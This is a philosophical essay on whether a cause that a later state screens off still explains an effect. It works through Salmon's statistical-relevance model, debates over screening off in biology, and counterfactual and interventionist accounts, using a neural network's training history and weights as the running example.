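# Does a cause still explain an effect once a later state screens it off?

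## The argument that a later state makes its history irrelevant

Many past causes affect the present only through something they left behind. In the philosophy of science, a later state *screens off* an earlier cause from an effect when the cause alone changes the probability of the effect, but makes no difference to it given the later state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) gives the example of unprotected sex, which causes AIDS only by causing HIV infection. Among people who already have the virus, those who caught it through sex should therefore be no more likely to develop AIDS than those who caught it some other way.

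To decide whether the unprotected sex still helps to explain the illness, or whether the infection alone now explains it, we need to distinguish two relations that people easily confuse. One fact is *evidentially relevant* to another when learning it should change the probability one gives the other. It is *explanatorily relevant* when it belongs in a correct answer to the question of why the other obtains. A falling barometer is good evidence of a coming storm but is not part of the reason for it.

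Artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI, raise the same question. A network's *weights* are a long list of numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets the weights by running the network on one example after another and adjusting them slightly each time to reduce the error. Once training ends, running the network requires only the weights and a new input, not the training examples. This chain has three stages: a *history* (the training run), a *state* (the final weights) and an *effect* (the behaviour). The same terms apply below to any chain of this form.

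### Screening off and the Markov property

Two events are independent when learning that one has occurred leaves the probability of the other unchanged. They are *conditionally independent* given a third factor when the same holds among cases that agree on that factor. Write H for the history, S for the state, E for the effect, and P(E | S) for the probability of E given S. The state then screens off the history when

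P(E | S and H) = P(E | S),

although H by itself does change the probability of E.

The term "screening off" comes from Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of physics and probability, whose book *The Direction of Time* was published posthumously in 1956. As Glymour points out in *As Time Goes By*, Reichenbach's notation leaves unclear whether the equation must hold only when the middle event happens or also when it doesn't. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2021) work through an example in *Screening off generalized* that shows why this matters. Queen Victoria's son Leopold had haemophilia, and so did Rupert, the son of Leopold's daughter Alice. If Alice is a carrier, with one faulty copy of the gene, Rupert's chance of the disease is one half whether or not Leopold had it. But "not a carrier" covers two conditions, no faulty copy and two faulty copies. If Leopold was ill, Alice has at least one faulty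 copy, so as a non-carrier she must have two, and Rupert is certain to be ill. If Leopold was healthy, a non-carrier Alice has none, and Rupert is certain to be healthy. Among non-carriers, then, Leopold's condition determines whether Rupert is ill, but it makes no difference once we specify whether Alice has zero, one or two faulty copies.

Whether a state screens off its history can therefore depend on how finely we describe the state. Here, "screening off" means the stronger relation, in which the equation holds for every value of the middle factor.

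Reichenbach recognised that two different causal arrangements produce this pattern. One is a common cause. A drop in air pressure lowers the mercury in a barometer and also brings a storm, so low readings and storms are correlated, but given the pressure, the reading makes no difference to the chance of a storm. Price (2026) explains in *Retrieving the Baby* that if two things vary together only because both vary with a third, holding the third fixed removes the correlation. He imagines two rare diseases that both depend on having a Y chromosome. They are correlated across the whole population, but a clinic that treats only people with a Y chromosome would not see this.

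In the other arrangement, a chain, the middle link screens off an earlier link from a later one, as HIV infection and a network's weights do. Probabilities alone do not distinguish a chain from a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) lists three structures compatible with Y screening off X from Z: X causes Y and Y causes Z, Z causes Y and Y causes X, or Y causes both X and Z. Intervening can reveal the difference, since pushing the mercury down by hand brings no storm, whereas a different training run may well produce different behaviour.

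A process has the *Markov property* when its present state screens off its whole past from its future. Training comes close to having it. In the simplest method, stochastic gradient descent, each step follows a rule that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write as

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η(t) ∇L(z, θ(t)).

Here θ(t) stands for the weights at step t, z for the current training example, L for the network's error on that example, ∇L for the gradient, which is the direction in which changing the weights would increase the error fastest, and η(t) for the size of the step. The right-hand side contains nothing earlier than the current weights, so two networks that reached the same weights by different routes would respond identically to the same examples from then on. Many training programs also keep running averages of past gradients. In those programs the weights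 alone don't determine the next step, but the property holds again if the state includes the averages.

Causal modelling uses a more general version, the *causal Markov condition*: given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything except its own effects.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer trained a network in one of two ways, each equally likely. Training yields one of two types of weights. Type 1 weights produce some behaviour, such as a false answer to a certain question, with probability 0.8, and type 2 weights produce it with probability 0.1.

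| | After history 1 | After history 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of type 1 weights | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Probability of type 2 weights | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Probability of the behaviour, weights unknown | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Probability of the behaviour, given type 1 weights | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Probability of the behaviour, given type 2 weights | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The third row follows from the others. The behaviour has probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73 after history 1 and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24 after history 2. Knowing the history therefore helps a lot in predicting the behaviour for someone who has not seen the weights, but it doesn't help someone who knows that the weights are type 1, because the probability is then 0.8 after either history.

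The gap of 0.49 between the histories follows from a formula that Atkinson and Peijnenburg derive, which is equivalent to one of Reichenbach's. In any chain in which the middle link screens off the first, the difference that the first link makes to the last is the product of the differences at the two steps. In the example, the history changes the probability of type 1 weights by 0.7, the weight type changes the probability of the behaviour by 0.7, and 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If either step made no difference, the history would make no difference to the behaviour.

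Later states are also evidence about the history. Someone who learns only that the weights are type 1 should raise the probability of history 1 from 0.5 to about 0.82, and someone who sees only the behaviour should raise it to about 0.75. Someone who already knows the weights are type 1 learns nothing more about the history by watching the network, because the weights screen off the history and the behaviour from each other.

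### The argument and its premises

None of this arithmetic is in dispute. The dispute is over what follows for explanation. The philosopher Wesley Salmon (1971) held that a screened-off property "no longer has explanatory value", and the rule he built on that idea has a controversy of its own. Applied to the three-stage chain, the argument goes like this:

1. The state screens off the history from the effect.
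2. If the state screens off the history from the effect, the history adds no information about the effect.
3. What adds no information about an effect does not explain it.
4. Therefore the history does not explain the effect.

The argument's conclusion is about explanation, not causation. Reichenbach still counted distant causes as causes. Under his definition, an event is not a cause of a later one if something earlier than the first event, or simultaneous with it, screens it off. He rightly left later events out of the test, since otherwise almost any intermediate step would disqualify everything before it. A defender of the argument can agree that training caused the behaviour and still hold that training has no place in the explanation.

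Premise 1 requires that the history reach the effect only through the state. A general result gives good reason to expect this of a network. Judea Pearl and Thomas Verma proved in 1991 that the causal Markov condition holds whenever each variable is a fixed function of its direct causes plus a random disturbance, and the disturbances are independent. A network's output is a function of its weights, its input and, in many systems, some random numbers that select among likely outputs. If the input and the random numbers have no separate connection with the training run, the weights screen off the training run from the output.

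In deployed systems, that assumption can fail. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly appended words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses this episode to illustrate superficial repairs. The images users saw then depended on something outside the weights. That alone would not falsify premise 1, because the added words might have no connection with the training run except through what the weights produced. But if a developer chooses the words based on what they know was in the training data, the history has a second path to the behaviour. In the worked example, if hidden text is added only after history 1 and raises the probability of the behaviour from 0.8 to 0.9 when the weights are type 1, someone who knows the weights but not about the text can learn something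 about the behaviour from the history. Premise 1 can be restored by expanding the state beyond the weights to include everything else the history left behind, including hidden prompts, filters and stored memories.

The phrase "adds no information" in premises 2 and 3 can mean two things. It may mean that the history carries no information about the effect at all. Premise 3 is then easy to accept. If a sorcerer casts a spell on table salt and the salt dissolves in water, the spell doesn't explain the dissolving, because salt dissolves with or without it. But on this reading premise 2 is false of the worked example, where the history raises the probability from 0.24 to 0.73. The phrase may instead mean that the history adds nothing for someone who already knows the state. Premise 2 is then true by definition, but premise 3 is a substantial claim that needs defending.

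A defender of premise 3 can appeal to the barometer. It also carries plenty of information about the storm, so the first sense of the phrase gives no ground for excluding it. We exclude it because its reading adds nothing for someone who knows the air pressure. The defender can fairly ask why this test should work for barometers but not for training runs, when the probabilities have the same form. The natural reply is that a training run causes the behaviour, while a barometer reading does not cause the storm. But that reply relies on a fact about causes that the probabilities did not supply. Shalizi, in *Distinctions That Make Differences to Chances*, makes the related complaint that the formalism in Salmon's book does not distinguish finding that a variable has some value from setting it to that value, although Salmon knew the difference well and appealed to experiments when he needed it.

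Most opponents of the conclusion therefore reject premise 3. Some hold that an earlier cause explains an effect if intervening on the cause would change the effect, even when the cause adds nothing once a later state is known. Others accept the argument as an answer to why a network with these weights behaves as it does, but deny premise 3 when the question includes why the network has those weights. Premise 3 also conflicts with *proportionality*, the requirement that a cause be described in exactly as much detail as the effect depends on. A vaguer description of the weights adds nothing to a complete list of them, yet it may explain the behaviour better.

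Historians, geologists and others who infer the past from its present traces have a narrower objection, to premise 2. They seldom know the whole present state, so they may still learn a good deal from its history. The same is true of a researcher who has every weight but cannot work out what the weights do. This objection is about evidence, and it leaves open whether the history explains anything.

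### How a thing works and how it came to be

Someone who asks "Why does the network do that?" may want either of two kinds of explanation. A *constitutive* explanation describes the processes that make up the thing and shows how they work. An *etiological* explanation traces the causes that led up to it. The terms come from Salmon (1984), who had by then given up trying to define explanation in purely statistical terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, he regarded them as two aspects of explaining one event.

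Research on neural networks divides roughly into work on the internal mechanisms of trained networks and work on how and why those mechanisms form. Mechanistic interpretability has mostly done the first, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points to how much of the second remains to be done. Biderman and colleagues go further. They argue that asking why a model gave a certain output for a certain input is useful, for product assurance among other things, but that the more scientific question is why the model developed the behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe two research programmes that address this question. Developmental interpretability charts the stages through which a network's capabilities emerge, while "interpretability across time" aims to predict undesirable behaviour during training and prevent it.

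The screening-off argument is most convincing on the constitutive question of how a given set of weights turns a prompt into an answer. A full understanding of the weights would supply everything the training records could add on that question. The argument does not address how the weights came to be as they are, because premise 1 concerns the behaviour and does not screen off the history from the state. History 1 still yields type 1 weights with probability 0.9, and history 2 does so with probability 0.2.

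The hard case is an etiological explanation of the behaviour itself, which traces an answer back from the output to the computation, then to the weights, and then, unless there is some reason to stop, to the training run. The argument gives a reason to stop at the weights. Biderman and colleagues argue for going further because an account of the training process applies to any model the process produces, not just to one set of weights. Their reason changes the *explanandum*, the fact to be explained. In the worked example, type 1 weights may be enough to explain why this network gave a false answer, but they do not explain why about 73 in every 100 networks with history 1 would do so, because that figure depends on how often the history produces each type of weights.

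## Salmon's rule that screened-off causes give way, and the dispute it started

The best support for stopping at the weights comes from the theory of explanation in Salmon's *Statistical Explanation* (1971). Salmon was arguing against Carl Hempel, whose account had dominated the subject since 1948. Hempel held that explaining an event means using general laws and particular facts to argue that one should have expected it. Salmon objected that such an argument can have true premises and correct logic and still cite something irrelevant. For example, every man who regularly takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy, and John Jones regularly takes his wife's, so he will avoid pregnancy. The pills are irrelevant because men don't get pregnant whether or not they take them.

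Salmon concluded that a fact helps explain an event only if it is relevant to the event's probability. He built a model of explanation on that idea, and the screening-off rule is part of it.

### Explanation as a division into classes

In Salmon's model, a request for an explanation has the form "Why is this x, which is an A, also a B?" The starting probability is the probability that a member of A is also a B. Suppose someone asks why a particular network from the worked example gave the false answer. Then A is the class of networks that the developer trained in either of the two ways, B is the class of networks that gave the false answer, and the starting probability is 0.485, the average of 0.73 and 0.24.

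To answer, we divide A into smaller classes in which B has different probabilities, and find the one x belongs to. A property is *statistically relevant* if dividing A by it changes the probability of B. A class is *homogeneous* if no statistically relevant property, known or unknown, would divide it further. Salmon excluded properties that nobody could identify without already knowing which members are B, because otherwise being B would itself count as a relevant property. A complete explanation consists of the homogeneous classes, the probability of B in each, and the class x belongs to.

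A further condition, that no two classes on the list may have the same probability, removes the history. If we divide the networks by both history and weights, we get four classes, in which the probability of the false answer is 0.8, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The condition requires us to merge the two classes at 0.8 and the two at 0.1, which leaves one class for type 1 weights and one for type 2. Salmon forbade unnecessary divisions because they leave fewer cases from which to estimate each probability and can make the remaining classes more mixed. For example, separating table salt under a dissolving spell from all other substances puts ordinary salt in the same class as sand and gold.

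An explanation of this kind need not make the event likely. Paresis, a form of paralysis and dementia, strikes only people with untreated latent syphilis, but most of them never get it. According to an encyclopedia Salmon cited, 28 in 100 develop paresis or another serious complication. He still counted syphilis as the explanation because it makes paresis much more likely than it is for people in general. He even accepted explanations that make the event less likely. If a coin with a 0.1 chance of heads comes up heads, the explanation is that an improbable thing happened, as it does one time in ten. Likewise, when a network with type 2 weights gives the false answer, its weights explain the answer although they made it improbable.

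Someone who has such an explanation knows every factor relevant to B and how to bet on any member of A. Salmon wrote, "What more could one ask of an explanation?" This is the strongest argument that earlier causes add nothing to an explanation once a later state screens them off. If explaining an event means assembling the facts that bear on whether it would happen, and the weights capture all those facts, the training run adds nothing. Salmon's model also gives a stopping point for tracing causes back. A training run has its own causes, including the developer's budget and the invention of the computer, and anyone who insists on including the run needs a reason to leave those out.

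### The rule and Salmon's examples

Salmon's definition of screening off adds a clause to the equation for conditional independence. In modern notation, D screens off C from B within A when

P(B | A and C and D) = P(B | A and D) ≠ P(B | A and C).

The equality means that C adds nothing to D. The inequality means that D does add something to C, so the relation cannot run in both directions. For a network with history 1 and type 1 weights, the three probabilities are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.73. The weights screen off the history, and the history does not screen off the weights. Salmon's rule is that when two properties both divide A in a relevant way and one screens off the other, the screened-off property must give way. He defined all of this by frequencies, without a separate idea of cause. (James Woodward's related notion of conditional irrelevance uses interventions instead.)

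Salmon introduced the rule to deal with symptoms such as the falling barometer. He granted that a symptom seems to have real explanatory value for people who don't know that it is only a symptom. By the same reasoning, the training run would have some explanatory value for anyone who has not examined the weights. But the concession fits awkwardly with the rest of his model, which requires a class to be actually homogeneous, not just homogeneous as far as anyone knows.

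Salmon's examples include causes as well as symptoms. He listed three ways to explain a case of measles: by the spots, by exposure to someone with the disease, and by the virus. The rule selects the virus over both the spots, which are a symptom, and exposure, which is how the patient caught the virus. In discussing paresis, he noted that latent syphilis screens off primary and secondary syphilis, which are earlier stages of the same infection. Exposure and the earlier stages are true causes, but the rule excludes them for the same reason it excludes the barometer.

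Salmon knew that causal chains have this structure. Late in the paper he described the events leading up to an event E as a series in which later members screen off earlier ones. He added that some earlier cause screens off everything that happens after E. He hoped this would help show why we explain events by their past and not their future. It also follows that every member of the series except the last must give way, but he did not draw that conclusion.

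That consequence undermines explanations that Salmon himself offered as model examples. An ice cube in a flask of cool water could in principle form by a chance gathering of slow molecules, but the far better explanation is that someone recently put it there. If we know that the ice cube was in the flask one second ago, learning how it got there makes no difference to the probability that it is there now. By the rule, then, we should stop citing the person who put the ice in and explain its presence only by the fact that it was there a second ago.

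### How much the weights and the history account for

Salmon also gave a measure of how mixed a class is. If we assign every member of A the overall probability of B, the error for each member is the difference between that probability and the probability of B in the homogeneous class it belongs to. The average squared error is the variance of the homogeneous classes' probabilities across the members of A, which Salmon multiplied by four so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. A sequence of coin tosses reaches 1 if half of them use a two-headed coin and half a two-tailed coin, because the overall probability of heads is one half, the correct probability for each toss is 1 or 0, and every squared error is therefore one quarter.

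In the worked example, 55% of the networks have type 1 weights and 45% have type 2, so dividing them by weights gives

4 × [0.55 × (0.8 − 0.485)² + 0.45 × (0.1 − 0.485)²] ≈ 0.49.

Dividing them by history gives

4 × [0.5 × (0.73 − 0.485)² + 0.5 × (0.24 − 0.485)²] ≈ 0.24.

The first result matches the 0.49 gap between the two histories only by coincidence. Salmon defined the measure for a division into homogeneous classes. The two histories are not homogeneous, so the second figure extends his formula to a cruder division.

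| How we divide the networks | Four times the variance |
|---|---|
| By history | 0.24 |
| By weights | 0.49 |
| By history and weights | 0.49 |
| By everything that determines the answer | 1.00 |

The last row assumes that the weights, the question and the program's random numbers together determine whether the false answer appears. Each probability is then 1 or 0, and the result is just under 1.

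On this scale the history accounts for about half as much as the weights. Adding the history after the weights contributes nothing, but if we start with the history, it contributes 0.24, and adding the weights contributes about 0.245 more. A defender of Salmon can fairly reply that the weights contribute something in either order and the history only when it comes first, which is the asymmetry that the inequality clause picks out. But this asymmetry shows that the weights are the better predictor, and concluding from it that the history explains nothing still depends on the rule.

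### Ever nearer causes

Salmon did not discuss neural networks, but his rule threatens to exclude a language model's weights, as well as its training run, from the explanation of its output. The model processes its input in a series of layers, each of which uses some of the weights to compute a new list of numbers from the previous one. The final layer produces a score for every possible next word, and the program picks a word at random according to those scores. Given the scores, the probability of each word is the same whichever weights produced them.

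Suppose A covers many similar questions instead of one. For networks with type 1 weights, 80% of the questions lead to scores that give the false answer a probability of 0.95, and the other 20% lead to scores that give it 0.2. The average is 0.8, as before. For a question in the 80% group, the probability of the false answer is 0.95 given the scores, with or without the weights, but 0.8 given the weights alone. This satisfies Salmon's definition, so the weights must give way to the scores, just as the history gave way to the weights.

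A defender could answer by including the exact weights and question in the same description. The scores can then be calculated from that description, so the two descriptions predict equally well and the inequality fails. The rule then no longer excludes the weights, but a sufficiently full description of the training run can avoid exclusion in the same way.

Once the program has picked a word and stored it in memory, the stored word in turn screens off the scores from what appears on the display. A continuous physical process may have no last link. Salmon (1978) noted in *Why Ask, "Why?"?*, in a different context, that the points of a continuum, unlike the links of a chain, have no immediate neighbours. If chance enters at every stage, so that each later state predicts the effect better than the one before, then every cause has a nearer one that displaces it, and the rule applied without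 limit would leave no cause to explain the effect.

The defender's best reply is to apply the rule only to candidates that someone has proposed. A person choosing between the training run and the weights would then choose the weights, without considering the scores. This avoids the regress, but whether the history counts as an explanation would then depend on who is asking and what they have compared it with, so the rule would no longer show that history in general explains nothing.

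The demand for homogeneity pushes explanations towards finer physical detail as well as towards later events. A class is homogeneous only if no further detail, even in principle, would change the probability of the outcome. Most everyday events would have to be described in terms of fundamental physics to meet this standard. Penicillin would not fully explain a recovery from infection, because some difference between patients presumably determines who responds to it. Salmon allowed for this by recognising classes that are homogeneous relative to current knowledge, but he chose the stricter requirement for his official model. Only the most fundamental physical explanations would then be fully satisfactory, although he had set out to describe how particular events are explained and drew many of his examples from ordinary life.

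Papineau (1978), in *Salmon, Statistics, and Backwards Causation*, raised the related objection that Salmon's procedure for inferring causes from probabilities would apply only to effects that are truly undetermined. When an effect has causes that fully determine it, Salmon's class is not homogeneous until it includes all of them. Yet medical and social researchers use much the same procedure because they don't know all the determining causes, and Papineau thought it worked well for them.

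Papineau also offered a way to separate true causes from symptoms. A fall in air pressure brings rain by making water vapour condense. Condensation can bring rain without a fall in pressure, as when someone seeds a saturated cloud, but a fall in pressure brings rain only if condensation follows. Papineau therefore says that condensation *eclipses* the fall in pressure as a direct cause of rain. The fall in pressure is still an indirect cause, because it causes the condensation. The barometer's reading causes neither condensation nor rain. Papineau was analysing causation, so his account leaves open whether indirect causes explain their effects, but it does distinguish training runs from barometers, which Salmon's rule treats alike.

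### Complete training records

The worked example describes each history only by type, so the history leaves the weights uncertain. Suppose instead that the developer has a complete record of a run. It contains the program, the starting weights, every training example in order, and the *seed*, a number from which the computer generates its apparently random choices. If training is deterministic, anyone who repeats the run from this record will get exactly the same weights.

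The record then predicts the behaviour as well as the weights do. If the run produced type 1 weights, the probability of the false answer is 0.8 given the weights, the record or both. The inequality in Salmon's definition fails, so the weights do not screen off the record and the rule does not apply. The rule excludes vague descriptions of the history but allows a complete one.

Dropping the inequality makes the argument worse, because the weights and the record then screen each other off. Given either one, the other adds nothing. The four-step argument would prove that the training run does not explain the behaviour and, with the two terms exchanged, that the weights do not explain it either.

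Salmon's instruction to choose the broadest homogeneous class does not break the tie. Many different runs could lead to the same weights, so the class of networks with those weights is broader than the class with one exact record. But we also have to merge classes with equal probabilities, and merging all the records that lead to a probability of 0.8 gives exactly the networks with type 1 weights. The two descriptions then pick out the same class, so neither gives a broader or more homogeneous class than the other. Anyone who prefers to describe that class by its weights needs a reason other than frequencies, such as the weights being closer in time to the behaviour.

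Real training runs are not always exactly repeatable. If many processors add numbers in an order that varies between runs, small rounding differences can accumulate and lead to different weights. The inequality could then hold again, perhaps by a tiny margin, and the rule would exclude even the complete record. It is hard to believe that whether training explains a network's behaviour depends on the order in which the processors added the numbers.

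### Genes, traits and natural selection

The longest argument over Salmon's rule took place in the philosophy of biology. An organism's *genotype* is the set of genes it carries, and its *phenotype* is its traits, such as size or colour. Genes generally affect an organism's survival through its traits. In "The Levels of Selection" (1984), the philosopher Robert Brandon argued that phenotype screens off genotype from reproductive success, and concluded that selection acts directly on phenotypes and only indirectly on genotypes. He also proposed screening off as a test of whether selection acts on genes, organisms or groups. He suggested that when one event in a causal chain screens off another, the event that does the screening is the better explanation.

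The case has the same form as the worked example. Suppose half the beetles in a population carry a certain gene. Among carriers 90% are green, and among non-carriers 20% are. All the other beetles are brown. A green beetle has a 0.8 chance of surviving to breed, and a brown one has a 0.1 chance because birds can see it. Carriers breed with probability 0.73 and non-carriers with 0.24, but among beetles of the same colour the gene makes no difference to the chance of breeding.

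Brandon's position is attractive if the question is why birds ate one beetle and not another. The birds react to colour, and would eat a brown carrier as readily as a brown non-carrier. But biologists also use natural selection to explain how populations change. Carriers make up half the beetles at the start and about 75% of those that survive to breed. If colour did not depend on the gene, their share would stay at half, however many brown beetles the birds ate. To explain the shift, we need the link between gene and colour as well as the link between colour and survival.

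McClamrock's *Screening-off and The Levels of Selection* (1995) identifies a more basic problem. Phenotype comes after genotype in the causal chain, so it would screen off genotype even if screening off had nothing to do with levels of organisation. A car's accelerator pedal, for example, affects engine speed by changing the throttle, which controls the flow of air. Given the position of the throttle, the pedal makes no difference to the speed. The throttle is nearer to the effect than the pedal is, but it doesn't belong to a higher level of organisation.

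The harder cases involve two descriptions of the same thing, where neither is nearer. McClamrock thought that screening off could still help, because each description can vary while the other stays fixed. Throttles can be butterfly valves or sliding valves, made of aluminium or plastic, and as long as they let the same air through, the engine runs at the same speed. The throttle's function then screens off its material. In the opposite direction, identical valves can do different jobs. A valve above the fuel jets of a carburettor controls how rich the mixture is, and the same valve below the jets controls how much of the mixture reaches the engine. (Stephen Yablo has a counterfactual version of screening off for comparing descriptions of a cause.)

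McClamrock's proposal works against single details such as the material of the valve. It works less well against a complete physical description of the engine, which would determine the air flow and so predict the speed at least as well as the air flow does. The complete training record revealed the same limit.

Elliott Sober, another philosopher of biology, criticised Brandon's proposals in 1992, and Brandon, Antonovics and colleagues replied in *Sober on Brandon on screening-off and the levels of selection* (1994). Wim van der Steen, in *Screening-Off and Natural Selection* (1996), argued that both sides had disregarded some of the problems. Brandon's claims are independent and differ in strength. Genes affect survival through traits, and screening off is reasonable evidence for this causal chain. McClamrock's objection applies to the proposed test for levels of selection, because an organism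 and its group exist at the same time and are not successive links in a chain. The claim that matters for training runs is that the screening-off event explains the effect better than the event it screens off.

Christopher Hitchcock challenged that claim in 1997. According to Brandon's *Reply to Hitchcock* (1997), Hitchcock doubted that the screening off of genotype by phenotype gives any support to explaining differences in reproductive success by phenotype alone. Brandon maintained that it does, and that Hitchcock's two supposed counterexamples fail. But even if they fail, the event that screens off in a chain is always the later one, so Brandon also needs a reason, beyond the probabilities that define screening off, to think that later causes explain better.

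### Salmon's turn to causal processes

By 1978 Salmon had abandoned the view that statistical relevance is enough for an explanation. He wrote that he no longer considered a list of relevant factors a complete explanation, or "much of anything in the way of an explanation". In a footnote he recalled having asked what more one could ask of an explanation, and presented the new paper as part of the answer. Sailors had long known that the tides follow the moon, but they did not understand why until Newton explained the connection by gravity. Salmon now held that a regularity like this needs a causal explanation of its own before it can explain anything else.

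Salmon's main example was leukaemia among soldiers who had watched a 1957 atomic test from close range. Eight of the 2,235 soldiers had developed the disease, more than normal. Studies of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors had shown that the risk depends closely on a person's distance from the explosion. To explain why one soldier fell ill, he began with the relevant factors, such as the soldier's distance, the size of the blast and the kind of shelter he was in. He then explained why those factors are relevant. Nuclear reactions release radiation, which travels outward, and some of it damages cells in a way that can later lead to leukaemia.

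Under the 1971 rule, these intermediate steps would have replaced the distance in the explanation. Two soldiers who received the same dose, one close to the blast behind a wall and the other further away in the open, should face the same risk, so dose screens off distance. Cell damage should in turn screen off dose. In the 1978 account, the steps between the blast and the illness make the distance explanatory. Salmon did not announce that he was withdrawing the rule for causal chains, but he no longer applied it to this chain. By the same reasoning, we could explain an answer by the training by showing how training shapes the weights and how the weights produce the answer.

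For this account, Salmon needed a way to tell causal connections from mere sequences, so he defined a *causal process* as one that can carry a mark. If a car scrapes its fender on a wall, the scratch stays as the car drives on. The car's shadow may bend as it passes over a wall, but it regains its shape on the other side, so the shadow is not a causal process. A *causal interaction* occurs when two processes meet and both change in connected ways.

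Salmon also noticed that a common cause sometimes fails to screen off its effects from each other. When a high-energy photon strikes an electron, there may be a 0.1 probability that a photon leaves with a particular energy and the same probability that the electron leaves with the remaining energy. If the collision screened off one result from the other, they would occur together with probability 0.01. Because energy is conserved, each occurs only if the other does, so the joint probability is 0.1. Reichenbach had believed that statistical relations were enough to define causal ones, but Salmon now thought that physical processes also had to connect the events.

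### Connection without relevance

Salmon's new theory had the opposite fault from the old one. Tracing processes and interactions shows that things are causally connected, but it does not distinguish the features that mattered from those that didn't. Hitchcock (1995), in *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance*, described a pool player who chalks her cue, strikes the cue ball and sinks the eight ball. The cue leaves a blue spot on the cue ball and gives it momentum. Both are marks in Salmon's sense, because the ball carries them across the table, but only the momentum helps to explain why the eight ball went into the pocket.

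In 1994 Salmon had replaced marks with conserved physical quantities, such as energy and momentum. Hitchcock showed that these also fail to pick out what is relevant to an effect. The cue ball carries three conserved quantities, linear momentum, angular momentum and electric charge, but only its linear momentum is relevant to the shot. He observed that our judgements of relevance roughly follow what would have happened otherwise. For example, the eight ball would still have gone in without the chalk, but not without the push.

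The objection also applies to training. A training run makes many lasting changes to a network's weights, and most of them may have nothing to do with a particular false answer. Showing that a causal process connects the run to the answer therefore does not identify which training examples, if any, help explain it. Someone who defends historical explanations by relying only on a causal chain would count irrelevant parts of the training as explanatory.

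In *Causality and Explanation*, Salmon (1997) accepted the criticism. He now held that an explanation needs both statistical relevance and a connecting process. He illustrated the need for a process with the example of a businesswoman who usually reaches her office at nine and makes instant coffee. On days when she takes an earlier bus, she arrives at eight to find a colleague from another site and freshly brewed coffee. Taking the early bus is statistically relevant to the presence of fresh coffee, but no process leads from the bus to the coffee pot. An appointment that her secretary made by telephone the day before causes both the meeting and the coffee.

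A baseball breaking a window shows why relevance is needed as well as a connecting process. Air molecules and the players' shouts also reach the glass at that moment, so processes connect them to the break. But windows almost never break when only air and shouting reach them.

Whether a distant cause meets this double requirement depends on how we test for relevance. In the 1997 paper, Salmon counted C as relevant to B if B has a different probability with C than without it. The training history meets both requirements, since the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.24 and a causal process connects the history to the behaviour. But Salmon also held that in statistical explanation we must ask whether other factors make a difference within the class of cases that share C. Among networks with history 1, the weights do. Once we take the weights into account, the history makes no difference. The reply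 to Hitchcock contains no rule for deciding whether the history should stay in the explanation in that case.

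## The view that earlier causes still explain their effects

Salmon's last account left open whether a training run still belongs in an explanation that already includes the weights. In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis held that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. A distant cause remains part of that history even when there is a nearer one, so the problem doesn't arise on his view.

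Lewis's example is a car crash caused by an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an oncoming car together. Each of these has its own causes, and Lewis counted those as causes of the crash too, as far back as the birth of the driver's grandmother. One event depends on another if, without the other, it would not have happened or would have been much less probable. An event's causes are all the events it depends on, either directly or through a chain of other events.

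If a network in the worked example had history 1, ended up with type 1 weights and gave the false answer, then by Lewis's standard, describing its training partly explains why it gave that answer. This is because the answer would have been much less probable with type 2 weights, and type 1 weights would have been much less probable with history 2.

On this view, two of the difficulties with Salmon's rule disappear. Lewis thought that causal processes in our world are mostly continuous, so we can trace a chain back as far as we like and still leave out links. Since no link displaces another, it doesn't matter if there is no last link. He also pointed out that if a set of conditions at one time is enough to produce an effect, so are other sets at later times, and perhaps at earlier ones. Given the question and the random numbers, a complete training record and the final weights could be two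 such sets, and we needn't choose between them.

Lewis counted even slight information as explanatory. Telling someone that a spy's presence at a sudden death was a coincidence explains something, because it rules out a plot. Similarly, a developer who reports that the false claim appeared nowhere in the training data explains a little about the answer, because the report rules out simple copying.

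The step-by-step rule is a more serious weakness. Suppose a corrupted file crashes a training run, and an engineer restarts the run from a backup, so that it ends with the same weights it would have had anyway. The restart depends on the corrupted file. The final weights depend on the restart, because the run would otherwise have stayed unfinished, and the answer depends on the weights. By Lewis's rule, the corrupted file is therefore a cause of the false answer, although the network would have given the same answer without the file. To deal with apparent failures of this kind, Hitchcock (2001) used equations that represent what depends on what to define an *active route* between two events. He argued that no active route joins the supposed cause to the effect in these cases.

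So a chain of dependence is not quite enough to show that training explains behaviour, just as Salmon's chain of physical processes was not. We also need to check whether changing the training would change the behaviour.

### Explanation and intervention

James Woodward made that check the centre of his theory. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, held that an explanation shows how the thing explained would have been different if conditions had been different. He used the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire, whose strength is

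E = λ / (2πε₀r),

where λ is the charge per unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. Anyone who has this formula can work out that doubling the charge would double the field, and that moving twice as far away would halve it. The derivation adds up the contributions of many short segments of wire, and the same method gives the field if someone bends the wire into a circle. It also shows what makes no difference, such as whether the wire is copper or iron.

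For Woodward, an explanation helps us answer what he calls *what-if-things-had-been-different questions*. John Jones's birth control pills don't explain why he doesn't get pregnant, because he wouldn't get pregnant without them either.

"What if" is ambiguous, however. There is a natural sense in which, if the barometer had not fallen, there would have been no storm, since a steady barometer would have meant steady pressure. To exclude this reading, Woodward considers only changes that come about through an *intervention*. Suppose we want to know whether X causes or explains Y. An intervention on X must meet three conditions:

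1. It changes X, and the change in X is entirely due to it.
2. If it changes Y at all, it does so only through X. It doesn't act on Y by another route, and it doesn't alter how Y responds to its other causes.
3. It is not correlated with other causes of Y, apart from those that lie on the route from the intervention through X to Y.

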